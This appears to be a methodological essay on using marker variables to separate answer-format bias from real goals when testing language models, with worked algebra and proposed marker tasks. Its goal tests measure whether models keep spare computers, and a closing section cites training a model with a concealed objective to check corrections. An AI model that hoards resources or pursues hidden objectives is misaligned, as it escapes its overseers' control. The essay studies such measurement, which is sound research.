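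Good markers are hard to find because the choice depends on the study. Liking one's neighborhood may be a reasonable marker in a study of accounting software but a poor one in a study of well-being. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* (Simmering, Fuller and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 398 articles and 41 unpublished dissertations that used markers, and found that many researchers chose inappropriate ones and often reported too little about the choice. In an interview about the review, *Marcia Simmering on the Detection of Common Method Variance* (Social Science Space, 2015), Simmering said she was surprised by how many researchers picked markers that could not properly capture method variance. She added that researchers often need to choose a good marker before they collect data. Many markers in published studies may therefore be scales that happened to be available.

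One response is to build a marker for the purpose. Brian Miller designed a scale called Attitude Toward the Color Blue to be unrelated to anything else in his data, and presented it at a conference in 2008. Other researchers began asking him for the items, and he later refined the scale with Simmering on several samples (Miller and Simmering, 2022, *Does Your Data Suffer from Common Method Variance*). Miller and Simmering consider most of the markers that researchers had called ideal to be far from ideal.

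Liking for the color blue is a convincing marker because there is no obvious reason it would affect someone's opinion of a manager. For a language model, an unrelated subject may not be enough, because a marker with right and wrong answers could still pick up general ability, as benchmarks do. Subtracting the marker's correlation with two goal tests from the correlation between them would be right only if ability affected the goal tests in the same way as it affected the marker.

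### Does the same method factor act on the marker?

A marker needs to use the same method as the tests but differ from them in content. Richardson, Simmering and Sturman (2009) included this requirement in their definition of an ideal marker. Podsakoff and colleagues summarize the definition as saying that researchers should choose the marker in advance, and that it should have no theoretical relation to the other measures but otherwise resemble them.

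The marker will underestimate the bias if its method is only partly related to that of the tests. In the fuller measurement equation, the marker's correlation with a test is the product of their method loadings and h, the correlation between their method factors. With loadings of 0.5 and h = 0.5, rM would be 0.125 instead of 0.25, and the correction would reduce the correlation between the tests only from 0.45 to 0.37. If h were zero, rM would also be zero, even if the two tests shared a strong method effect.

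A marker cannot detect some biases even when its format is identical to that of the other questions. One example from Podsakoff and colleagues is implicit theories, people's beliefs about what goes with what. An employee who believes that supportive managers produce helpful teams may rate a manager as supportive and then rate the team as helpful to match. The answers about the color blue will not show this bias, because the employee has no theory connecting blue to either. They also will not show a wish to appear consistent across related questions. A language model that takes both resource tests in one conversation could make its later answers match its earlier ones, and an unrelated marker in the same conversation might not show this.

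Researchers want a marker with unrelated content so that its correlations come only from method. But some method effects occur only between measures that respondents see as related, and the less related the marker seems, the less it can detect these effects.

Williams, Hartman and Cavazotte responded by changing the definition of a marker in *Method Variance and Marker Variables* (2010). They require a marker to be unrelated in content to the variables under study and also to pick up at least one source of bias that a theory of how people answer the questions would predict. Williams and McGonagle (2015), in *Four Research Designs and a Comprehensive Analysis Strategy*, use satisfaction with one's community as an example of a marker in a study of job satisfaction. People whose answers reflect a generally good mood will rate both higher. But the two requirements can conflict. A good job may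 pay for a better neighborhood, and then the correlation between the two ratings is partly real.

Another remedy is to measure a suspected cause of bias directly and control for it. For example, a researcher who thinks that people are trying to make a good impression can include a social desirability scale, which measures that tendency. Williams and McGonagle call this a measured cause variable. It leaves less doubt about which bias the researcher has removed, but researchers can measure only a few causes directly. For a language model, one such variable would be its tendency to choose one option label, which researchers can estimate from balanced items.

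Williams and McGonagle recommend combining a marker, a measured cause of bias and an unmeasured method factor in one statistical model. Simmering also came to prefer several measures. In the second part of the 2015 study, she and her colleagues compared six possible markers with direct measures of causes of bias in two data sets. In the interview, she said that adding only one marker or one direct measure is probably not enough to detect method variance reliably.

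In Yetton and colleagues' data on technology use, the pair of methods that a study used to measure usefulness and use explained 56.1% of the variation in the correlations that studies reported. They therefore suggest taking rM from two measures that should be unrelated but that use the same pair of methods as the two tests of interest. If one goal test is multiple-choice and the other is an agent task, researchers would correlate an unrelated multiple-choice test with an unrelated agent task. This makes h the same for the marker pair as for the goal tests. Yetton and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because it misses biases that come from the respondents themselves or from how particular people respond to a particular method.

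### Does the method affect every measure equally?

The derivation assumes that both tests and the marker have the same loading, m. Lindell and Whitney conceded that this is unrealistic but defended it as a reasonable approximation that would seldom change a study's conclusions. The algebra shows how large the error from this approximation can be.

Suppose two tests measure unrelated traits, with method loadings of 0.8 and 0.3, and the marker's loading is 0.5. The tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, all of it from the method. The marker correlates with them at 0.40 and 0.15. Using the smaller value gives

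(0.24 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.11

when the right answer is zero. The correction has removed only about half of a spurious correlation. Using the larger value instead would give −0.27, a negative relation that doesn't exist either.

Now suppose both tests have method loadings of only 0.3, the marker has a loading of 0.8, and the trait contributes 0.20 to the correlation between the tests. The observed correlation is 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, and the marker correlates with both tests at 0.24. The correction gives

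(0.29 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.07

With the true method loadings, the corrected correlation would be 0.20 / (1 − 0.09) = 0.22, so the marker correction has removed most of a real relation here.

The two examples follow one rule. When researchers use the marker's smaller correlation, the amount wrongly left in the numerator is

smaller test loading × (larger test loading − marker loading)

The correction removes the right amount when the marker's method loading equals that of the more strongly affected test, even if the two tests are unequally affected. It removes too little if the marker's loading is lower and too much if it is higher. Researchers can't check this with a single marker, because its correlations with the tests give only the products of its loading and theirs. They need further information, such as a second marker, to separate the marker's loading from the tests' loadings.

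Method loadings differ in real data. In the study of 164 manufacturing plants that Podsakoff and colleagues include in their averages, managers rated their plant's performance on price, quality, product image and product features. Method accounted for 4% of the variance in the price ratings (a loading of 0.2) and 20% to 25% in the other three (loadings of about 0.45 to 0.5). Lindell and Whitney's approximation would be good for those three measures but poor for price, perhaps because price is less a matter of opinion than image is.

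The premise fails most badly when a method raises one score and lowers another. In the earlier example of two tests of the same goal, the keeping option was A in one and B in the other, so a lean toward A reduced their correlation to 0.24. A marker that measures this lean equally well would correlate with the first test at 0.25 and with the second at −0.25. A researcher who uses the positive value gets (0.24 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.01 and concludes that the tests have nothing in common. The correct figure is 0.49 / 0.75 = 0.65. Podsakoff and colleagues note that the correlational version of the technique assumes that a shared method can only inflate correlations. The marker's opposite signs would have revealed the problem here, so researchers should look at all of a marker's correlations before choosing one.

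### Do method effects add or multiply?

The correction subtracts the same amount from every correlation, which is appropriate if the method adds the same amount to each. Some researchers have questioned whether traits and methods act independently. A shared method might instead strengthen relations that already exist, multiplying every correlation by, say, 1.5. Two measures with a true correlation of 0.40 would then have an observed correlation of 0.60, but the correlation between unrelated measures would stay at zero. The marker would therefore correlate with nothing, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the data were free of method variance.

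Language models could produce something similar. A model with no strong preference about the spare computers might choose A by default, while a model with a strong preference might ignore the labels. The lean toward A would then affect answers most where the goal is weakest, so no single method loading would describe the whole panel. This is a conjecture, but a default answer would naturally work this way.

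Researchers can test the premise if they have measured several traits by more than one method. If method effects add, same-method correlations should exceed different-method correlations by the same amount, whether the relation is weak or strong. In the invented matrix for resource-keeping and approval-seeking, the gap is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 for different goals and 0.74 − 0.49 = 0.25 for repeated measures of the same goal. If method effects multiply, the ratio of the two correlations should be constant instead of the gap. The test needs the multiple methods that the marker was supposed to replace, so a study that used only one method has to assume the premise.

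### The factor-analytic version

Williams and colleagues developed a version of the correction that does not require equal loadings. It uses confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify which items measure which construct and then check how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. The model represents each construct as a latent variable, an estimate of what its items share after random error is removed. The marker is also a latent variable, so it needs several items of its own.

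The researcher fits a series of models that differ in what the marker may influence.

| Model | What it assumes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | All constructs, including the marker, may correlate | Estimates how well each item measures the marker |
| Baseline | The marker is unrelated to the other constructs and their items | Serves as the model without method effects |
| Method-C | The marker also affects every item of the other constructs, all equally | Against Baseline, tests whether method variance is present |
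| Method-U | The marker's effects on those items may differ | Against Method-C, tests whether the effects are equal |
| Method-R | As in the better of the two method models, but with the correlations between constructs fixed at their Baseline values | Against that better model, tests whether method variance biased the correlations |

Each comparison tests whether the more flexible of two models fits better by more than chance would explain. A chi-square statistic measures misfit, and the threshold depends on how many extra numbers the more flexible model estimates. With two constructs of three items each, Method-C estimates one number that Baseline doesn't, the common effect of the marker, so misfit must fall by more than 3.84 for the researcher to conclude that method variance is present. Method-U estimates six separate effects instead of one, which is five more, so the threshold rises to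 11.07. Method-R fixes the correlation between the constructs at its uncorrected value. If this increases misfit by more than 3.84, the correlation without method variance differs from the uncorrected one, and the researcher concludes that the original estimate was biased.

The second comparison tests whether the marker affects all items equally, which the simple formula has to assume. The last one separates method variance from method bias, since a method can affect all the items without changing the correlation between constructs much. Williams and McGonagle also include an intermediate model, in which the marker's effect is equal for items of the same construct but can differ between constructs. This model would suit Spector's view that method biases are specific. A single marker will still miss any bias that doesn't affect it.

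Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. In a small sample, modeling a real method effect may not improve the fit enough to cross the threshold, and the researcher would then keep a model that omits the effect.

The factor-analytic version also has a weakness that the simple formula avoids. It treats everything the marker's items have in common as the method factor, but the items share a real attitude as well as a method, since someone who likes blue on one item will probably like it on the next. Suppose every item in the study, including the marker's, loads 0.7 on its own content and 0.5 on the method factor, and the two constructs of interest truly correlate at 0.41. Items from different constructs then correlate at 0.49 × 0.41 + 0.25 = 0.45. The marker's items correlate with each other at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and only about a third of that comes from the method.

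The correction therefore removes only about a third of the method's contribution, or 0.08 out of 0.25. Factor analysis would estimate the correlation between the constructs at 0.45 / 0.74 = 0.61 without a marker and 0.56 with it, still far above the true 0.41. The simple formula assumes equal loadings, which makes the marker's other content irrelevant, so it subtracts the full 0.25 from the correlation between items. Each version handles a problem that the other does not. Researchers who use the factor-analytic version would do better with a marker whose items have little in common besides their method.

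### How well the correction performs

In a simulation, unlike in a real survey, researchers know the true correlation and can compare the estimate with it. Richardson, Simmering and Sturman (2009) simulated 691,200 data sets in which method variance was absent, affected all constructs equally, or affected them unequally. They compared three corrections with making no correction: the simple marker formula, the factor-analytic marker, and a model with an unmeasured method factor.

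None of the techniques did well enough for general use, including the unmeasured factor, which had a 41% success rate. Richardson and colleagues also concluded that researchers would get more accurate estimates by leaving their data uncorrected than by using the factor-analytic marker. But Simmering later said in the interview that the study had found markers potentially useful for detecting method variance. Detection is easier than correction, because a marker can correctly show that a method effect exists and still give a poor estimate of its size.

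In *Ideal, Nonideal, and No-Marker Variables*, Williams and O'Boyle (2015) disputed Richardson and colleagues' conclusion about correction. In their simulations, correcting with the factor-analytic marker usually gave estimates close to the true correlation, with much smaller errors than making no correction. Large errors occurred when the marker correlated with the other scales more strongly than markers do in published organizational research. Williams and O'Boyle argued that Richardson and colleagues had overstated the problem by giving weight to conditions that researchers rarely meet.

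The dispute is therefore partly about which simulated conditions resemble real studies. Williams and O'Boyle have the better argument for organizational surveys if markers in those surveys correlate only weakly with other scales. But a weak correlation can mean either that there is little method variance or that the marker has failed to capture it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations in a simulation because they set the amount of method variance themselves, but with real data they can't do so from the weak correlation alone.

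Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006), in *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, surveyed 227 people and compared the marker technique with established ways of detecting method variance. The techniques gave similar results, with method variance present but not large. Malhotra and colleagues then applied the marker technique to 216 correlations from published research on information systems. They estimated that a shared method had inflated these correlations by about 0.10 or less, and most of the significant ones remained significant after the correction.

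That estimate depends heavily on how they chose rM. They had no planned markers for the published studies, so they used the smallest and second-smallest correlations in each. In their collection of studies, Sharma and colleagues also found an average inflation of about 0.10 when they used the smallest correlation, but the other five rules gave averages from 0.16 to 0.28. The agreement between techniques in the survey of 227 people is also limited evidence, since several techniques can miss the same bias.

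Leonard, Simmering and Wall (2024) examined how people respond to markers to find out what markers measure, in *A metacognitive approach to understanding what marker variables measure*. They compared four markers in two samples and found that all four produced similar reactions. The factor-analytic technique showed method variance in both samples but no bias in the correlations, which they take to suggest that worries about inflated results may be exaggerated. But they also found evidence that people's wish to be consistent and their beliefs about what goes together affected the relations between the main measures. Podsakoff and colleagues think a marker is unlikely to detect these biases, so the finding of no bias is hard to rely on.

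Supporters and critics of the technique agree on more than this record suggests. Yetton and colleagues, who doubt its validity, still accept Lindell and Whitney's view that using it is better than ignoring method bias. Williams and McGonagle, who favor statistical models with markers, strongly recommend that researchers build procedural remedies into their studies and call statistical methods alone less desirable. Podsakoff and colleagues go further, concluding that none of the most popular statistical techniques controls for method bias satisfactorily.

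The favorable simulations are less reassuring for language models than for people. Williams and O'Boyle found large errors when markers correlated strongly with the other scales, but they could set those cases aside because they are rare in organizational surveys. They may be common with language models, because Plisiecki and colleagues found a broad dimension across questionnaires on very different subjects. A marker chosen from those questionnaires could easily correlate with the others more strongly than markers do in surveys of people, and researchers would not know whether to subtract that correlation as method variance or keep it as content.

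## Building a marker task for language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the marker variable correction to language models. In AI research that does use a marker, the respondents are people. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), for example, tests a questionnaire about leadership in organizations and uses a color preference as its marker. The marker task described here is therefore a proposal. It would copy the method of the goal tests, including their layout, labels and scorer, but the model would make a decision unrelated to the goal. Whether this would work depends on how much a model's habits of answering carry over from one subject to another.

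### A model's offset and its judgments

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, came closest to such a design. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how concrete, how funny or how closely tied to morality each word is. Each model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in all. For each property, Kriegmair and Wulff split a rating into five parts:

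rating = overall average + word effect + model offset + specific judgment + random error

The word effect is how far the models as a group rate a word above or below the average. The offset is how far one model's ratings lie above or below those of the other models, regardless of the word. The specific judgment is what that model consistently adds or subtracts for a particular word.

Suppose concreteness ratings average 3.0, the models as a group rate "harbor" 1.5 points above that average, and one model rates every word 0.4 points higher than the others do. If that model gives "harbor" a 4.6, its specific judgment is 4.6 − 3.0 − 1.5 − 0.4 = −0.3. Its rating is above the group's 4.5 but falls slightly below it once the 0.4-point offset is removed.

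On average, word effects accounted for 32.1% of the variance and specific judgments for 16.9%, with offsets and random error making up the rest. The share of specific judgments ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without specific judgments, the same analysis gave a share below 0.033%, so the method did not create them. The specific judgments also formed a pattern, since a model's own judgments on 13 properties explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of its judgments on the fourteenth as another model's did.

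Models therefore differ in ways that a general lean cannot explain, and correcting only for the lean would leave those differences in place. This is compatible with the large response biases that Meyer and colleagues found in questionnaire scores, because averaging over many items largely cancels out judgments about single items but keeps an offset that raises every answer.

Kriegmair and Wulff analyzed each property separately, so their study doesn't test a marker. A marker works only if a model that gives high ratings for concreteness also tends to give high ratings for other things. The ratings are public, so other researchers could correlate the models' offsets on two properties, but with only ten models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. An offset is also not always a method effect. A model that rates most words as relevant to morality may tend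 to choose high numbers, or its ratings may reflect a broad view of what is morally relevant.

### Three marker tasks

The table gives a possible marker for each of three common kinds of goal test.

| Goal test | Marker task | Marker score |
|---|---|---|
| Rate agreement with "Spare capacity is worth keeping" from 1 to 5 | Rate agreement with "The word *harbor* names something a person can touch" from 1 to 5 | Average rating over equal numbers of concrete and abstract words |
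| Choose between (A) keeping and (B) returning spare computers | Choose between (A) a list of rivers and (B) a list of minerals to put in alphabetical order | Share of choices for A, with each list equally often in each position |
| Manage rented computers in a simulated office for 20 steps | File weekly reports in the same office, with the same tools, for 20 steps | Share of reports left in the default folder, counted by the same program |

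In the rating task, a model with no lean should average about 3, because the concrete and abstract words balance each other. An average of 3.6 would indicate a lean toward agreement. The score depends on the direction of the answers rather than their accuracy, which removes some of the effect of ability. A model that often confuses concrete and abstract words errs in both directions and still averages about 3. Many of the words should be moderately concrete, because a model that already rates "harbor" 5 cannot show a lean toward agreement by rating it higher.

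The marker should also use the same scale labels as the test of goals. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, the offset accounted for a substantial part of the variance in morality ratings, whereas the models mostly agreed with one another on concreteness. Morality was also the only property that models rated by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The concreteness scale ran from "very abstract" to "very concrete". Either the subject or the labels could explain the larger offset for morality, so a concreteness marker with its original labels might miss a lean toward "agree".

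Goal tests written in the first person may need a different marker. Plisiecki and colleagues linked much of the agreement between questionnaires to how readily models claim to have feelings. A question about harbors would not measure that readiness, but the item about liking the color blue might, because a model that avoids claiming any likes would reject it too.

A forced-choice marker could copy the layout in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), where twenty models chose between pairs of tasks and then had to do the ones they had chosen. In the marker, the model would choose between two lists and then have to alphabetize the one it picked. The lists are never perfectly interchangeable, since a model may prefer rivers to minerals, so each list has to appear equally often as A and as B.

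A marker made of arbitrary items can overstate the method effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias appeared mainly when the two options were nearly equal in value to the model. This supports the earlier conjecture that a default answer matters most where a preference is weak. Suppose a language model leans toward answer A enough to choose it in 65% of pairs when it has no preference between the items. Under a standard logistic model of choice, the same lean would raise its overall share of A choices from 50% to only 56% if its preferences were strong enough to pick the better item 90% of the time without the lean. The arbitrary marker would then show a method effect of 15 points when the effect on the goal test was 6. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by choosing marker pairs for which the model's preference is about as strong as in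 the goal test.

Agent tasks need the most care, because their method factors may have nothing to do with labels. In the task about spare computers, keeping a computer requires no action, but returning it requires a command. A model that tends to leave things alone would therefore look as if it wanted to keep resources. The filing task copies this feature, since the model can leave a report in the default folder or use a command to move it to an equally suitable one. But nobody knows what share of reports a model with no tendency either way would leave in place, so this marker is informative only for comparing models or versions.

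*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes risk-taking experiments that altered four models' internal activity to make them behave as if they had received particular instructions. As a control, the experiments also used alterations that captured only the difference between a small number and a large one. These changed behavior more than the instruction-based alterations did, by 2.9 against 1.9 in a card game and by 1.5 against 0.55 in a balloon-pumping game. A model that simply tends toward large numbers could therefore look like a risk-taker. A marker for such a game should have the model choose a harmless number, such as how many copies of a report to print.

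The same experiments also tested an alteration that captured rating format, taken from neutral sentences such as one about a tidy desk. It had no clear effect on either game, so a rating marker cannot replace an agent marker.

### Estimating the method's contribution with two markers

The simple marker formula assumes that the marker and both tests have the same method loading. A second marker makes this assumption unnecessary. Write a and b for the method loadings of goal tests x and y, and c and d for those of markers 1 and 2. If the markers are unrelated in content to the goals and to each other, every correlation that involves a marker is the product of two method loadings:

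r(x, marker 1) = a × c

r(y, marker 2) = b × d

r(marker 1, marker 2) = c × d

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels c and d. What remains is a × b, the method's contribution to the correlation between the goal tests:

method part of r(x, y) = r(x, marker 1) × r(y, marker 2) / r(marker 1, marker 2)

Suppose the goal tests correlate at 0.50, test x correlates with marker 1 at 0.40, test y correlates with marker 2 at 0.30, and the markers correlate with each other at 0.40. The method part is 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.30, which leaves 0.20 for the goals. To express this as a partial correlation, researchers divide by the variation that remains in each test after removing the method:

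partial r = (0.50 − 0.30) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the two tests have equal method loadings, then a² and b² are both 0.30 and the result is 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29. Moderately unequal loadings barely change this result. For example, loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 also give 0.29. Under equal loadings, marker 1 correlates at 0.40 with both tests, so the single-marker formula would give 0.17 with marker 1 and 0.29 with marker 2. A researcher with only one of the markers would not know how much to trust the result.

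The two-marker estimate also works in cases where a single marker failed. For the unrelated tests with method loadings of 0.8 and 0.3, a single marker with a loading of 0.5 left a spurious correlation of 0.11. Adding a second marker with a loading of 0.6 gives an estimated method part of 0.40 × 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.24, which is the entire observed correlation. When the keeping option is A in one test and B in the other, one of the correlations with the markers is negative, so the estimated method part is −0.25. Subtracting it correctly raises the correlation from 0.24 to 0.49.

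If the tests use different methods, each test must be paired with the marker for the *other* test. If marker 1 copies the method of x, marker 2 copies the method of y, and the two method factors correlate at h, the correct method part is a × b × h. Pairing each test with its own marker gives a × b / h, which is too large. Pairing x with marker 2 and y with marker 1 puts h in the numerator twice and in the denominator once, which leaves a × b × h. With all loadings and h at 0.5, the crossed pairing gives the correct value of 0.125, while the matched pairing gives 0.50.

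Comparing the pairings is useful even when all the tests appear to share one method. If there is only one method factor, both pairings should give the same estimate apart from sampling error. A clear difference indicates either a second method factor or a marker whose content is related to one of the goals.

The check cannot detect content that the two markers share only with each other. If this content raised their correlation from 0.40 to 0.60, the estimated method part would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, and both pairings would be wrong by the same amount. Two sets of word ratings would therefore make a poor pair. A better second marker might have the model agree or disagree that various household objects are longer than a pencil. The markers must still correlate clearly, because dividing by a correlation near zero can produce almost any estimate.

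### A version for a single model

With one model, researchers can change the format of both the goal test and the marker and compare how much the scores shift. Suppose the model keeps the spare computers in 80% of trials with labeled options and in 60% when it answers in its own words, a difference of 20 points. On the marker, it picks the list labeled A in 62% of trials and picks the same lists in 50% without labels, a difference of 12 points. If labels add the same number of points whatever the subject, a general lean toward A accounts for 12 of the 20 points. The other 8 may be a format effect specific to the content. For instance, the labels may make the question about computers look like an exam on prudent management.

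One advantage of the marker over the goal test is that researchers know what an unbiased score would be. The lists alternate between positions, so an unbiased model chooses A half the time. Researchers can therefore tell the direction of the bias from the 62%, but they can't tell from the goal scores of 80% and 60% which format is closer to the truth.

Chance can easily produce a difference of 8 points. The difference is calculated from four percentages, and with 200 trials for each, its standard error can reach 7 points. Distinguishing 8 points from zero with confidence would take about 600 trials for each percentage. Those trials should cover many scenarios, since repeating one scenario 600 times gives a precise result only for that scenario.

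Each trial also needs its own random seed, the number that determines how a model samples its words. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had models answer the same set of questions many times. Answers in the same run tended to be right or wrong together when they shared a seed, because a random draw that favored the letter B favored it throughout the run. This tendency was not detectable when every answer had its own seed. Reusing the same worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect to sharing a seed. Scores on a goal test and a marker could likewise correlate only because the two tasks shared a seed.

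Researchers should also choose which parts of the format to vary. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models while rewording four parts of the prompt without changing its meaning. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the question did. A researcher who only paraphrases the scenario would therefore miss the larger effects. Larger changes of format can even reverse comparisons between models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the ranking of three small models often changed between closed questions, rating scales and open answers.

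### Does a lean carry over to another subject?

Both versions assume that a model has a similar lean in the marker and the goal test. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested a closely related assumption with 12 open-weight models and ten sets of questions. They used a sample of questions to estimate how strongly each model favored each answer option, and subtracted this lean from its answers to the rest. They then took the lean estimated from one set and used it to correct answers to another set of the same question type, with the same model and prompt format.

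The transfer succeeded in 200 of 912 cases, or 21.9%. A transfer counted as a success if the borrowed correction kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy achieved by a correction estimated on the target set. This is a strict standard, and the borrowed corrections still reduced bias slightly on average. Even so, the results show that a model's lean depends on the subject as well as on the format. When the prompt format changed, only 10.4% of transfers succeeded, so even small departures from the goal test's layout could spoil a marker.

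These results weaken the single-model version most, because it needs a model's lean on the marker to match its lean on the goal test in percentage points. The panel version requires only that models with a stronger lean on one tend to have a stronger lean on the other. If every model's lean doubled from the marker to the goal test, the two leans would still correlate perfectly across models. Bhatt and Ivanova did not measure that correlation, so their study doesn't show whether the panel version works.

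One possible response to the sensitivity to subject is to remove the subject altogether, but this has had mixed results. Contextual calibration, introduced in 2021, gives the model "N/A" in place of a question and records which answer it favors. When Bhatt and Ivanova tried this on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, it reduced bias on all four sets of yes-no questions. On four-option knowledge questions, though, it lowered the accuracy of the model without instruction training by 9.5 to 14 points and increased its bias.

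A likely reason is that a model can find meaning in an empty question. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward yes. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposed using random words from the test's own material instead, but *Batch Calibration* reports that these can also mislead a model. A marker should therefore be a real question that the model can answer sensibly. Even a well-chosen marker will miss method effects that only the goal's content triggers, such as a habit of giving the answer that sounds responsible.

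### Ability and trained habits

A marker may also pick up something besides the method, most likely general ability, because ability affects so many tests. Suppose the goal tests and both markers have method loadings of 0.5, and ability has a loading of 0.4 on each goal test and 0.6 on each marker. The method contributes 0.25 to the correlation between the goal tests, and ability contributes 0.16. Each goal test correlates with each marker at 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the markers correlate with each other at 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. The two-marker formula then gives 0.49² / 0.61 = 0.39, so it removes the 0.25 that comes from the method and nearly all of the 0.16 that comes from ability.

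Whether this is a mistake depends on why ability affects scores on the goal tests. If stronger models score higher because they understand the scenario better, ability is a nuisance and removing it helps. But stronger models may actually pursue the goal more, in which case the correction removes real agreement between the tests. With a trait loading of 0.7, a correlation of 0.57 between goal and ability would produce the ability loading of 0.4, and the correction would remove 0.14 of real agreement.

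To deal with ability, Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main dimension of the correlations from every benchmark in future studies. This would be risky in a battery of goal tests, where the main dimension could be the goal itself. It is safer to remove ability from the markers only. This changes each marker's method loading, but the change cancels in the two-marker formula, just as c and d did. In the example, the estimated method part returns to 0.25, and any real link between ability and the goal remains in the goal scores. The ability test has to use a different format from the markers, because otherwise removing ability would also remove the method factor the markers are meant to measure.

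Instruction-following can contaminate a marker in a similar way. Some models may answer the goal test directly but refuse to choose between two lists because the choice is trivial, or ask which one the user would prefer. Dropping their refusals would bias the marker toward the models that comply. Even rare failures can affect many questions. In Ali's study of 24 models, only 1.3% of replies were unreadable, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions. Researchers should report refusals and unreadable answers separately, and check whether models that produce many of them also have unusual goal scores.

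Training can also make a marker task measure something nobody intended. If developers train a model to leave files alone unless a user asks for changes, that training will affect its filing score. It may also make the model reluctant to return computers without permission. The shared tendency could then count as either a method effect or a real goal, depending on what the researcher wants to measure.

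### Panel size and model families

The two-marker estimate multiplies and divides correlations that each have sampling error. With 50 unrelated models, the estimate of 0.30 in the worked example has a standard error of about 0.16, by the usual large-sample approximation. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to about 0.6, so the method could account for none or all of the observed correlation of 0.50. The remaining 0.20 has a similar error, and distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 130 unrelated models. Detecting the method factor takes fewer models, since a correlation of 0.40 between a goal test and a marker is clearly significant with 50. A panel of that size can therefore show that the tests share a method effect, but not how much agreement would remain after removing it.

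Real panels contain models that are related to one another, which makes the errors larger. Developers release several sizes and versions of the same model, and others train new models from existing ones. Suppose a panel has n models in families of k, and family membership accounts for a share f of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores. Their correlation then varies as much as it would in a panel of

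n / (1 + (k − 1) × f²)

unrelated models. With 50 models in ten families of five and f at 0.7, this comes to about 17. The standard error of a single correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.24. The panel used by Desai and colleagues, with 53 models in 31 families, would be equivalent to about 39 if its families were equal in size.

How similar related models are depends on what researchers measure. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors among 349 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A panel of only the best models may therefore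 provide less independent evidence than its range of developers suggests.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports even more overlap, with 17 image-processing models carrying only as much information as fewer than three independent voters. However, much of that overlap could come from questions that are hard for every model, and overlap of that kind would not weaken the evidence from a correlation across models. The gap between error correlations within families (0.67) and across families (0.53) is a better guide to family resemblance.

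Models in the same family may share answer leans less than they share errors. *GYROval* (2026) describes the preference for an answer slot as a fixed offset specific to each model, not to its family. Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections also rarely transferred between models of the same family, with a success rate of 10.4%. If so, related models are closer to independent respondents when we estimate the correlation between a goal test and a marker. If family accounts for 70% of the variance in the goal test score and 10% in the marker score, f² in the formula becomes 0.7 × 0.1, and the 50 models count as 39 instead of 17. The effective number of models does not increase for the correlation between the two goal tests.

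Researchers usually estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from their own data and recalculating the result for each. If they draw single models, they count five closely related models as five separate pieces of evidence, and the interval is too narrow. Drawing whole families, as Desai and colleagues did, keeps related models together, but it works poorly when there are few families. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such a bootstrap as a check on other methods and warns against using it as the standard remedy for a small number of groups.

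The relationships between models are sometimes secret or unknown. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. When the weights are available, researchers can test whether two models came from separate training runs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses such a test to confirm that a leaked Mistral model was related to Meta's Llama 2.

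Researchers should therefore also repeat the analysis without each model and each family in turn. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Among Ali's 24 models, a preference for certain answer letters was the largest shared influence after overall skill, but its size depended heavily on one small model, which answered A in 81% of its replies. A weaker pattern remained after he rotated the options, but it disappeared when he removed one model from each of two pairs of near-duplicates. A marker correction based on such a panel could mostly reflect the habits of one or two models.

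### Testing the correction on models with known goals

Researchers need models whose goals they already know to test whether a correction leaves the goal intact, because agreement between markers cannot show this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and had teams of auditors try to discover it. To test a marker with the same approach, researchers could train some copies of a model to keep resources, train others to favor option A regardless of the subject, and give a third group both kinds of training.

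The invented numbers below illustrate a successful correction when option A is always to keep the computers. The corrected score is the goal score minus the marker's distance from 50%.

| Training | Goal score | Marker: share of A | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Goal only | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Habit of choosing A only | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| Both | 90% | 65% | 75% |

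The correction removes the 15 points that come from the habit and preserves the 30 points that come from the goal. Researchers need both results, because a correction that did nothing would also preserve those 30 points. If training the goal also raised the marker from 50% to 60%, the corrected difference would shrink from 30 points to 20, and researchers would know that the correction was removing part of the goal's effect.

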